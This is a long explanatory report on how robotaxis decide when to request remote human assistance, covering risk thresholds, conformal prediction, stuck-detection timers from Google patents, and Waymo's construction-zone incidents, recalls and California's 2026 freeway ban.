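*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* studies classifiers that can decline to answer. It notes that the probabilities needed for the best rejection rule are "usually unavailable", and proposes learning a score that only ranks cases by risk. A vehicle could use such a score to decide when to request help. If riskier scenes reliably score higher, engineers can try several cut-offs and count the errors and requests each produces, without knowing the exact p.

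*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A robotaxi using this approach would have one threshold for traffic cones and another for school buses, each based on how well its software has handled that kind of scene.

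Overconfidence is far more dangerous than excessive caution, at least until unnecessary requests begin to overload the agents. In the first worked example, an unnecessary request wastes at most 13, the full cost of asking. A missed request can waste up to 987, if the vehicle was certain to make an error that costs 1,000.

This gives a vehicle another reason to ask even when its estimated chance of error is low. Suppose the software estimates a 0.5% chance of error, well below the 1.3% threshold, but in one of every 50 such scenes it has badly misread the road and the true chance is 50%. The average chance of error is then about 1.5%, which is above the threshold, so asking is worthwhile. The software can't tell which scene it has misread, so the vehicle has to ask in all 50. Whether a company would accept so many extra requests depends on what they cost, and methods that detect unfamiliar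 scenes could reduce the number.

### A guarantee without accurate confidence

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even when the software's confidence scores are inaccurate, because it checks them against past cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person. They tested it on robots that handle objects, not on vehicles.

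Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then scores each option. The method uses 400 earlier scenarios with known correct answers to calculate how high an option must score to stay in consideration. If only one option passes, the robot acts. If both bowls pass, it asks which one.

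The user chooses the success rate, such as 90%, and the method sets the cut-off low enough for the correct option to pass at least that often. This works even if the model's scores are poor, but poor scores let more options pass, which leads to more requests for help. Ren and colleagues reported that the method needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the earlier ones and the human answers correctly, so that e is zero. Neither condition is assured on a street. The first is doubtful when a robotaxi enters a new city or meets a kind of roadworks it has never seen.

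The number of labelled scenarios also limits what the method can guarantee. With 400 scenarios, it can't guarantee an error rate below about one in 400 unless it keeps every option, which means always asking. Guaranteeing at most one error in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 scenarios. A large robotaxi fleet could collect that many, but it would have to keep collecting them as the roads and its software changed.

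Later work has refined the method and moved it closer to driving. *LBAP* (2024) combined the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. *SafePath* (2025) applied conformal prediction to navigation. Its planner generates several candidate paths and hands the decision to a human if they differ too much. Otherwise, it takes the path with the lowest expected collision risk. A stricter similarity requirement produces more requests for help, and at a setting of 0.85 the planner made none.

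*SafePath* presents never requesting help as an advantage. Under the cost rule, this is true only if the planner's chance of error stays below e + w/C in every scene. Agreement among the paths is also weak evidence of safety, because one mistake about the road can produce several similar and equally bad paths.

*AURA* (2026), a system for navigating city streets with shared human control, tests for danger more directly. It projects the planned path onto the front camera's image and calls for a human takeover if more than 10% of the path overlaps with walls, obstacles or other impassable areas. In its evaluation, a vision-language model also checks whether the path follows the human's instructions, by comparing it with the known correct path. A robotaxi in service could not run this second test because it would not have the correct path to compare against.

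## How a vehicle recognises that it is stuck

A vehicle is stuck when it makes no progress along its route and has no ordinary reason to wait, such as a red light. Once it has stopped behind an obstacle, its software can detect trouble by measuring how far the vehicle has travelled in the past minute, without estimating its own chance of error. This distance is easy to measure, but it can be hard to judge whether the vehicle has an ordinary reason to wait.

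### Stuck or only waiting

The California Public Utilities Commission announced in November 2024 that robotaxi companies would have to report when their vehicles get stuck. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* calls these cases "stoppage events", in which vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be."

A car can be stationary without being stuck. At a red light, in a traffic queue or in front of a pedestrian, it can normally just wait for the way to clear. But a van blocking its lane may stay for 20 minutes if the driver has gone indoors, so the car has to find a way round it.

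A deliberate safety stop can also look like a failure. On March 7, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped beyond the barrier arm of a railway crossing but short of the tracks, and a train went past. Waymo said the lights had only just started to flash and that stopping before the arm would have risked a collision from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026). The company called this a "controlled stop" more than 8.2 feet from the tracks. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* notes that Texas tells drivers to stay at least 15 feet from the nearest rail. If Waymo's account is right, the car stopped in a poor place but wasn't stuck, because it could drive on after the train.

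A vehicle in a minimal risk condition has also stopped on purpose, but it may need help to start again. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he did not know whether Waymo's cars keep moving safely, reach a minimal risk condition, or "simply pause" while they await assistance. Drivers behind a car that has paused in a traffic lane see it as stuck, though it may be waiting for an answer.

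### Signs that a vehicle is stuck

The vehicle's planner may find no path that satisfies its rules. *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015), a patent granted to Google, describes a car with a large object blocking the whole road ahead. The shoulder and the road behind are clear, but the car's rules require it to stay on the road and not back up. It is stuck because it can't follow its planned path without relaxing a rule. The software can detect this almost at once, without waiting to see whether the car makes progress.

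A stuck vehicle doesn't have to ask a human for help straight away. *Managing Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles in Certain Situations* (2023), a patent application, describes a planning system that detects when the vehicle is stuck and then engages a separate system for planning manoeuvres. The vehicle could wait to request help until that system has failed too.

Repeated failed manoeuvres are another sign that a vehicle is stuck. In December 2025 a Waymo car blocked a small bridge in Venice, California, during a boat parade. A witness quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025) wrote that it kept moving forward and then back, and put the blockage at "45 minutes or longer". If each attempt restarts a timer, a car can do this indefinitely without counting as stuck. Software could avoid this by counting attempts and, for example, sending a request after the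 third reversal within 20 metres.

Other traffic can also show that the problem is the vehicle's lane rather than the whole road. A rider caught in Atlanta's floods in May 2026 told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026) that cars in the left lane under a bridge were getting through easily. Her Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck. Seeing other vehicles pass is good evidence that the road is open, but following them may still be unsafe, because they may be crossing a solid line or driving through water that a cautious driver would avoid.

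### A simple rule with a timer

The simplest rule is to request assistance when the vehicle has advanced less than d metres along its route in the last T seconds, not counting waits that the software can explain. Herbach and Fairfield use timeouts of 5 and 600 seconds to show why a plain timer works badly. With d set to 5 metres, the table applies these timeouts to a van double-parked for 12 minutes on an otherwise empty street and to a traffic light that stays red for two minutes. It also includes a 15-second timer that doesn't count time spent at red lights.

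| Timeout | Double-parked van | Two-minute red light |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, no exclusions | request after 5 seconds | false alarm after 5 seconds |
| 600 seconds, no exclusions | request after 10 minutes | no request |
| 15 seconds, red lights excluded | request after 15 seconds | no request |

The short timer would also make a car request help while waiting behind a van that had paused for ten seconds to let someone out. If each of the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026 met ten long red lights an hour, they would send 30,000 needless requests an hour. Each of the roughly 70 agents on duty would get one about every eight seconds.

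The long timer avoids these requests but leaves a rider sitting behind a parked van for ten minutes. No single timeout solves both problems unless some stops are excluded. It would have to exceed two minutes to avoid a request at the red light, and the car would then wait at least that long behind the van before calling for help.

Exclusions only work if the software can identify why the car has stopped. A car tenth in a queue may not be able to see the traffic light. The software may also keep applying an exclusion after the reason for it has ended. A woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that did not move when their light turned green, and finally called the police, according to Motor1.com's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. The exclusion for red lights should therefore end when the light changes, and it needs its own time limit in case the software misreads the light.

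How long a vehicle has waited is evidence of why it has stopped. Suppose a car stops 100 times behind a stationary vehicle, which is in a queue 90 times and parked 10 times, and half of the remaining queues start moving every 10 seconds. After 20 seconds, about 22 queues are left, so the chance that the vehicle ahead is parked has risen from 10% to 31%. It reaches 64% after 40 seconds and 88% after a minute.

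If the vehicle ahead has its hazard lights on, the starting chance might be 50%, and it would reach 80% after only 20 seconds. Better recognition therefore allows a shorter timeout without more false alarms. *Determining the stationary state of detected vehicles* (Silver and Ferguson, 2017), another Google patent, describes software that classifies stationary vehicles as short-term or long-term, partly by visible signs on the vehicles. The distinction also matters for driving, because a car that mistakes a queue for a row of parked cars may try to overtake it.

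### Google's patented timers

Google filed Herbach and Fairfield's application in 2013, when Waymo was still a Google project. The patent's main example works as follows:

1. If the car is gaining speed or is already above a threshold speed, it is not stuck. The threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 3 metres per second.
2. If the car has detected a traffic light, stop sign or warning light, it is not stuck, although the inventors allow for an exception when it has waited there too long.
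3. If the car is waiting for a user's input, such as a destination, it is not stuck.
4. Otherwise, the software identifies the cause and starts a timer. The example values are 8 seconds for another vehicle, 12 for an unknown object in the car's path and 18 for a pedestrian.
5. When the timer runs out, the software checks whether the same cause is still holding the car back. If so, the car sends a request. If not, the software may look for another cause.

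If a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle are both in the way, the software can run a timer for each, and either timer can lead to a request for remote assistance. If the car starts moving again, it can cancel the request.

The timers can also depend on the place. If the car hasn't driven there before, it waits 12 seconds when the blockage is in the kerbside lane and 15 seconds otherwise. If a vehicle has blocked the same spot before, but not recently, it waits 10 seconds. If someone reported such a blockage within about the past 15 minutes, the car reuses the earlier timer. The inventors also suggest accounting for the time of day, since schools cause more blockages in the morning and early afternoon.

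The long timer for pedestrians makes sense because most of them soon move on. The eight-second timer for vehicles is harder to defend. The inventors reject a five-second timer partly because it would send alerts in stop-and-go freeway traffic, but cars there often stand still for eight seconds too. To be useful in a traffic jam, the system would need to sort stationary vehicles, much as Silver and Ferguson do.

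*Methods and systems for providing remote assistance to a stopped vehicle* (Dolgov and Herbach, 2021), a later Waymo patent, proposes a "rewind mode" that gives the agent earlier information. Waymo's agents have such a tool today, but the company hasn't disclosed whether its cars use any of the patented timers.

### Timeouts on the public record

No robotaxi company has disclosed how long its vehicles wait before they count as stuck. The nearest thing to an official number is in AB 3061, a bill from California's 2023–2024 legislative session. The bill would have defined "vehicle immobilization" as a stop of at least 180 seconds in an active traffic lane, unless the state's motor vehicle department chose a shorter time. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers or goods would not have counted.

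The 180-second threshold would have determined which stops a company had to report, not when a car should ask for help. Three minutes would be a very long time for a car to wait before first asking for help.

Under California's 2026 rules, a company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can have its vehicles leave an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Neither limit determines when a vehicle must recognise that it is stuck.

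Figures on how long stoppages last would help outsiders judge whether the cars call for assistance soon enough. Waymo has to report stoppages to the CPUC but has redacted their duration, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a San Diego climate campaigner.

### Moving without getting anywhere

In a case reported around January 2025, a Waymo car circled a car park eight times with a passenger aboard, and the passenger nearly missed a flight, according to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026). The passenger contacted customer support, which began troubleshooting. It is not known whether the car had already requested remote assistance.

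Google's patented method would probably never have counted this car as stuck, because it was moving faster than the threshold speed. Its planner may also have found a valid path on every lap. A rule based on distance travelled would fail too, because the car kept moving. If each lap was 150 metres long and took 50 seconds, the car would have driven 1,200 metres in eight laps, taking under seven minutes, and ended up where it began.

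The software should therefore measure the distance left to the destination and record the shortest distance reached so far. On the invented lap, the car reaches its closest point within the first 50 seconds. With T at 60 seconds, it would send a request early in the third lap at the latest. Legitimate detours would cause some false alarms, because they can take a car further from its destination for several minutes. The software could reduce these by also requiring that the car has passed the same point more than once.

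Even this rule can miss a problem that spans several vehicles. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes empty Waymos that repeatedly circled a cul-de-sac. Waymo called it a routing problem and told CBS News that it had "already addressed this routing behavior", according to Feedbagel's *Waymo autonomous vehicles stuck circling Atlanta cul-de-sac due to routing glitch*. If each car drove in, turned round and left, it may have followed its route exactly. Only software or staff comparing many cars' routes would notice the problem. After residents put out a traffic-calming sign, a dozen or more cars gathered in the cul-de-sac and were more obviously stuck.

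### Robotaxis that block each other

On December 6, 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo acknowledged that two of them had bumped slightly while making multi-point turns. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that the third appeared to have stopped when it sensed them.

When two cautious cars meet like this, each may wait for the other to move. A traffic queue clears from the front, but waiting longer won't clear this deadlock. A timer like the patent's eight-second one would detect it quickly. The two cars might then send requests to different agents, each of whom would see only a vehicle in the way. The company could solve this by linking the requests and having one agent decide which car moves first.

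The resident who filmed the cars said they were signalling for help and guessed that a protocol kept them still after the contact, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*. The guess about the protocol is plausible, since a car has good reason to stay put after a collision. But the resident could not see the cars' messages, and flashing hazard lights do not prove that a car has requested help.

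### When the car rejects the advice

Lou Pizzichillo was taking his first Waymo ride in Atlanta in autumn 2026 when the car stopped at a parking lot exit, in front of a height barrier hung with chains. It began a three-point turn but stopped sideways across the road, with parking structures on either side. His video is the only evidence of this, and Attack of the Fanboy could not verify Waymo's side for its article *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*.

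The car's screen displayed a message that a team was working to get Pizzichillo moving. A representative then tried to get the system to "detect that there is a way out of here", but said the car was "not taking my suggestion", so he would bring in another specialist. The message suggests that Waymo knew about the problem before the representative spoke, but it is unclear whether the car requested help or someone at Waymo noticed the problem first.

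A vehicle's ability to reject advice is usually a safeguard, but it can prevent remote agents from helping when the vehicle has misread the scene. If the software mistook the hanging chains for a solid barrier, it would have rejected any path under them, no matter how many agents proposed it. The car may instead have lacked room to finish its turn, in which case it was right to reject the advice. The video doesn't show which of these happened.

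In Herbach and Fairfield's design, the assistance centre can address such misreadings by sending a path that ignores all or part of a detected object. It can also temporarily lift a rule, such as one against driving on the shoulder. The car may still check the path before following it. Ignoring detected objects would help with harmless chains, but it would also make it easier for a mistaken agent to send the car into something solid. Waymo has not disclosed whether its agents can tell a car to ignore an object.

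### Stopped on the tracks

On Monday, November 16, 2026, a Waymo car stopped on the trolley tracks at San Diego's County Center–Little Italy station. The crossing gates came down around it, and it then backed through them. The transit agency is investigating and has contacted Waymo and the CPUC, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* describes the video: the car hesitates under flashing red lights, reverses, breaks the gate and then drives clear of the tracks while a train passes in the background. It reports that nobody was aboard, but Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* relays a station guard's account that two passengers had got out when they saw the gates falling. Both may be right if the passengers left before the video began.

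Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the event, so the public doesn't know whether the car sent a request, whether an agent told it to reverse, or whether its software decided to reverse on its own.

A stuck-detection rule could make this situation worse. Google's method treats a warning light as an ordinary reason to wait, so it might not count a car on the tracks as stuck when a train is coming. Even without that exclusion, a timer could be too slow. Suppose a train arrives 25 seconds after the lights start flashing. If the car waits 12 seconds before it sends a request and an agent takes 8 seconds to answer, the car has only 5 seconds left to get clear.

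As in a freeway lane, the car should move somewhere safer before it asks for help. A broken gate is much less serious than a collision, and witnesses in San Diego thought the car had done the right thing in the end. Better still, a car should not enter a crossing until it has room to stop on the far side. If the software can't determine whether there is room, the car should request help before it reaches the tracks.

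A vehicle can leave the tracks before calling for help only if its software knows where the tracks are. On January 7, 2026, a passenger fled a Waymo that had driven onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, with trains approaching from both directions. IBTimes UK reported that the car then reversed along the tracks and had gone by the time the police arrived. In this case too, it is unknown whether the car had asked for help.

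### When someone has to go to the car

At the San Francisco dead end, a worker in a safety vest opened the driver's door of the car that was sideways. The car then backed up by itself, which let another car out. In San Diego, a Waymo worker drove the damaged car away.

A stuck car that starts moving again on its own can complicate the rescue. In 2021, a Waymo minivan got stuck at an intersection in Chandler, Arizona, and the company sent a roadside crew. When the crew arrived, the van drove off, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road, according to The Verge (2021). Once a crew is close, it would be safer for a car to stay still unless it is in immediate danger, even if its software has found a way out.

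Crews also need a clear road to reach the car. On July 4, 2026, fireworks crowds and road closures in San Francisco stranded about a dozen Waymos, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that Waymo's roadside staff cleared some cars and tow trucks removed others.

No company has disclosed how many failed suggestions or minutes of waiting lead it to send a crew. AB 3061 would have produced some evidence. LegiScan's copy of the bill requires a description of how each stop was resolved, and an earlier draft listed whether the vehicle drove away or was removed by a remote operator or tow truck. These records, combined with the time of the first request, would show how often a car had requested help too late for advice to work.

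## Construction zones, closed lanes and outdated maps

Roadworks are the standard example of a situation that prompts a request for remote assistance, because they can change a road before the map is updated. A robotaxi typically carries a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and compares it with what its sensors detect. Overnight, a road crew can close a lane or send traffic across a painted line. A person looking at the scene can usually tell what the crew intended and explain it in a few words.

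Temporary instructions generally take priority over permanent ones. Cones override painted lines, and a worker with a flag normally overrides the cones. These instructions can contradict each other, for example when a crew finishes its work but leaves the cones out. Jacobs points out in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that signs vary from site to site and cones shift.

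To get through a construction zone, a car has to notice that the road has changed, work out which lanes are open, and sometimes decide whether it may break a normal traffic rule. A remote human can help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Waymo had trouble with roadworks before it carried passengers on freeways. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and other barriers or broken traffic laws. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the agency also learned of apparent problems when the cars entered construction zones. It closed the case after Waymo issued two software recalls.

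### When the map still looks right

Some changes are easy to detect. If a city rebuilds a junction and moves a kerb by three feet, the car's software can measure the difference between the kerb's position on the map and the position its sensors detect.

A temporary lane closure may leave the kerb, paint and lane where the map shows them, even though cars are no longer allowed to use the lane. Software that only checks whether the map matches the road would miss the closure. The vehicle's software has to give cones and signs more weight than both the map and the paint.

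In August 2023 a Cruise car drove into wet concrete at a San Francisco paving site. The city's public works department said that cones and workers with flags had marked the site. It isn't clear whether the car requested remote assistance before it drove in. The street was still there and fresh concrete is flat, so the software may have mistaken the concrete for ordinary road. In that case, the concrete would not have triggered a request.

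A remote agent can't correct this kind of mistake unless something alerts the agent to the car. The company can help prevent it by telling its cars about planned closures. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, said transport agencies are already working to feed construction information into data exchanges that connect to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Such feeds would help most with scheduled work, less when a crew starts early or closes a different lane than announced, and hardly at all when police stop traffic to remove a fallen ladder.

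### Which lanes are open

Once the software has recognised roadworks, it has to determine which area the cones close off. If the cones stand 100 feet apart along a closed freeway lane, each gap is roughly six car lengths long, and software that treats each cone only as a separate obstacle could steer the car between them. The software needs to join the cones into a line and treat that line as a continuous barrier, even where a fallen cone has left a wider gap.

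On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the automated driving system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These two causes can reinforce each other. Suppose the software chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, and staying in a lane where other cars are squeezing in has a penalty of 40. Entering a lane that may be closed has a penalty of 100 times the estimated chance that it is closed. If the software estimates that chance at 30%, the penalty for entering is only 30, so the car goes in. Better recognition might raise the estimate to 90%, which would keep the car out. Doubling the penalty for closed lanes would also keep it out,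 since a 30% chance would then give a penalty of 60.

Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner works this way, but its software fix addressed both causes. The company said the update was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

In the invented example, the car keeps moving, so stuck detection would not trigger a request, but a confidence threshold could. Under the cost rule, a 30% chance of driving into a lane full of workers is ample reason to ask. The car also needs something safe to do while it waits, because at 65 mph it travels about 760 feet in eight seconds. It should stay out of the doubtful lane and slow down if traffic allows, and enter only if the answer supports it.

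### Permission to break a normal rule

A car may identify a closure correctly and still have no permitted way through. Cones may lead across a solid line or onto the shoulder, a situation the AVSC's director used to illustrate a confirmation check. The remote agent then has to judge whether the road crew has replaced the normal rule, as well as whether the path is clear.

Some of the rules about where a robotaxi can drive come from the company. On the night of April 16, 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot went down a closed road at a Highway 101 on-ramp. Waymo said the car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, out of the traffic lane. It could not reroute because the only other way was the freeway, where Waymo then used its cars only with a human driver. Human drivers and other Waymos followed the first car in, and six Waymos were involved in all, according to The San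 Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

California's utilities commission had approved Waymo's use of freeways for passengers the month before, so the restriction was apparently Waymo's own. An agent might have understood the scene at once and still lacked the authority to send an empty car onto the freeway. Waymo sent roadside staff, who cleared the lanes within 30 minutes, though it is unclear from the company's account whether that was counted from the start of the incident or from when the staff were sent. Waymo also didn't say whether any of the six cars had requested remote assistance. A witness wrote that a couple of people had meanwhile moved some cones and a sign to let traffic through.

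Human help is most useful for working out which lanes are open. An agent who can see an arrow board or watch where other drivers go can often settle the question with one answer. To approve an exception to a rule, the agent also needs authority from the company, which must decide beforehand which exceptions it will allow.

A robotaxi can request help appropriately and still receive bad guidance. In May 2021, a Waymo van got stuck in Chandler, Arizona, after it stopped because of traffic cones and contacted remote staff. Waymo later said the staff had given the van incorrect guidance, which made it harder for the van to resume its route. The company did not publish what the van had asked or what the staff had told it. This is still the clearest public case of a car requesting help at roadworks, and the request is evidence that the van detected the problem.

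### Sharing an answer with the fleet

One agent's answer could help every car that later reaches the same cones. The nearest disclosed example is the blocked on-ramp in San Francisco, where Waymo directed other cars to alternate routes after six got stuck. Waymo could therefore pass on the location of a closure, but it has not disclosed whether an agent's answer about a particular lane automatically reaches other cars.

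Waymo also uses advance information to plan routes. When its freeway rides returned in July 2026, it told customers that a car might avoid the freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo's example was heavy traffic, and Engadget suggested that construction might be another reason.

Sharing one agent's answer with other cars saves many requests, but it also means one mistake can affect many cars. Suppose 200 cars pass a set of cones in one night, and agents answer wrongly 0.5% of the time. If every car asks separately, the company should expect about one wrong answer a night. If the first answer goes to all 200 cars, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but with sharing, a single agent's mistake could send many cars towards a road crew.

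The company can reduce this risk by sharing reports of closed lanes at once, but getting the same second opinion on reports of open lanes as it would for a school bus. Wrongly reporting a lane as closed sends some cars on a detour, while wrongly reporting it as open can put workers in danger. Each car should still check for itself that a lane reported as open is clear. Both kinds of report also need an expiry time, because the crew may move the cones an hour later.

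Fast sharing would have been particularly useful in 2026, when several Waymos often made the same mistake on the same day.

### The spring freeway closures

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars in the city did the same on April 19. Waymo's filing called the closures "pre-planned", so in principle the cars could have had that information before setting off. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including some to improve awareness of closures. The seven Bay Area entries followed a month later, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

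Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of those seven cars, although Waymo's filing did not identify individual trips. Slade posted about the ride on May 19. He told CBS News (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*) that the car struggled to merge where lanes came together, then accelerated down a construction lane for about 20 seconds, with police in the distance. He put its speed at 70 mph.

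Slade said that "no one was picking up" during the drive. A Waymo representative spoke to the couple only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood. She told them that, from what she could see, the experience had seemed stressful. She had evidently seen some of the ride, either live or in a recording. It is unclear from Slade's account whether the car had requested help itself, because a passenger would not necessarily know.

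Waymo did not state in the filing whether any of the 13 cars had asked for help, or what remote staff had told them. In the version NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but did not mention remote assistance. In the July 2 version, it added that it had enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter freeway construction zones.

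The phrase could mean a new type of request, a new tool for agents or an automatic alert. Waymo evidently expected that some cars would still enter construction zones after the repair. Help at that point can get a car out sooner, but it comes too late to keep the car away from the workers. If the car's software is at all uncertain, it would be better to request help before the car enters the ramp. A car on a city street is usually moving more slowly than one on the freeway, and it can often take another route while it waits for an answer.

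Waymo finished installing the new software on June 29. According to its filing, the company began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but passenger rides on freeways did not resume until July 29, starting in Phoenix. The company credited the return to "advanced scene recognition" and changes to routing, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

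### Closed lanes in October and November

The next known incidents began about nine weeks later. The car news site AutoSpies, describing Waymo's later recall filing, reported that the company's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury.

In the best-known closed-lane incident, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated it to November 5. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the three cars entered on separate occasions, but other outlets described a single incident.

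How far apart the cars arrived matters for judging how well Waymo shares information. Waymo may have had no time to warn the second and third cars if they drove in close behind the first. If the cars arrived well apart, Waymo should have been able to keep the others away after the first car's mistake, provided it knew about the mistake.

The dates don't quite match either. The three incidents on November 9 could be the three Burlingame entries under a different date, or three more cars could have driven into closed lanes four days later. The second would be worse for Waymo, because it would mean the company was still running driverless freeway trips after Burlingame and a widely filmed encounter with the police.

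*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with 11 incidents in 40 days, after a recall for much the same problem. The number of freeway trips in that period would show how rare the mistake was per trip, but even rare incidents would not be isolated if they had the same cause.

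The cars presumably had the extra remote assistance capability that Waymo had described in July. Public accounts of the October and November closures don't establish whether any car used it, when a car sent a request or what an agent replied. The most useful detail would be how long before or after entering a closed lane a car first contacted an agent. A request sent before entry would suggest that the agent answered wrongly or late, or that the car went ahead without an answer. If the car sent no request until afterwards, the software had probably failed to detect the closure or had placed too much confidence in its planned path.

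### The rolling roadblock

On November 6, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) was slowing traffic on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared from the road. Officers call this a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic behind them and leaving an empty stretch of road ahead. Hogan was confused the first time he encountered one while driving, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

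A traffic break may be harder for software to recognise than a line of cones. The closure moves, it isn't on any map, and the lanes beyond the patrol cars look open because the police have just emptied them. A planner that treats a patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle may try to go round it.

The Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reported that it came up to the held traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap. AutoSpies reported that the car had also briefly used the shoulder. It eventually stayed behind with the other traffic. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reported that it was unclear whether anyone was aboard.

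The car may have hesitated because it was waiting for an agent's answer, but a planner switching between two possible paths would look the same on video. The CHP said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, from which Potter reasonably concluded that the officers and the car's remote operators had not coordinated. The car could still have contacted an agent by itself.

An agent who saw the patrol cars' lights and the stationary traffic could probably have given the right answer in one word, but it would have had to arrive before the car moved into the gap. A car that can't determine why police are weaving across a freeway should stay behind them while it requests help, since waiting only causes the same delay that every other driver is already accepting.

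### California's ban and the November recall

The DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit on November 11 to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and announced the restriction on November 17. It said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" there because they kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The ban covers both driverless service and testing.

The agency said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Repeating the same kind of mistake is stronger evidence against the summer repair than a new kind would have been. The repair may have prevented some entries, but it did not make the cars reliable at the task that had prompted the recall.

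Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides nationwide on the same day California restricted them, a spokesperson told Kelety. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it was continuing freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. In May, the company had restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered construction lanes. In the autumn, it paused rides nationwide nearly six weeks after the first incident it later reported.

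On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086000 with NHTSA over the closed lanes, and a separate recall over police hand signals. The closed-lane recall covers the whole fleet, including cars with the sixth-generation driving system, according to AutoSpies, whereas the June recall covered only the 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo said on November 20 that it was still developing the remedy, The Straits Times reported. Until the remedy is ready, Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways as a safeguard.

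Before California lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV has not said publicly whether a request for remote assistance would count as an adequate response. It could count if the car requests help early and stays out of the closed lane while it waits, but a car that requests help only once it is among the workers has already failed the most important part of the test.

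Waymo has given no date for its return to freeways. Philip Koopman told The New York Times that the company needs freeways to serve airports, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had made before. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers, but that a car can identify everything on the road and still fail to understand the context.

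## Detecting scenes the system has not been prepared for

Timers that detect a stuck car and detectors that spot roadworks only catch problems that engineers foresaw. A car can drive at full speed into a scene nobody prepared it for without setting off a timer. Runtime anomaly detection is software that checks, as the car drives, whether the car's other software is reliable in the current scene. When it raises an alarm, the car could slow down, change its route or request remote assistance. The best detectors catch most strange scenes in tests, but such scenes are so rare on real roads that most alarms would be false.

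### Four kinds of unfamiliar scene

A scene is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data that engineers used to train or test the system. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. For remote assistance, it helps to separate four cases that need different responses.

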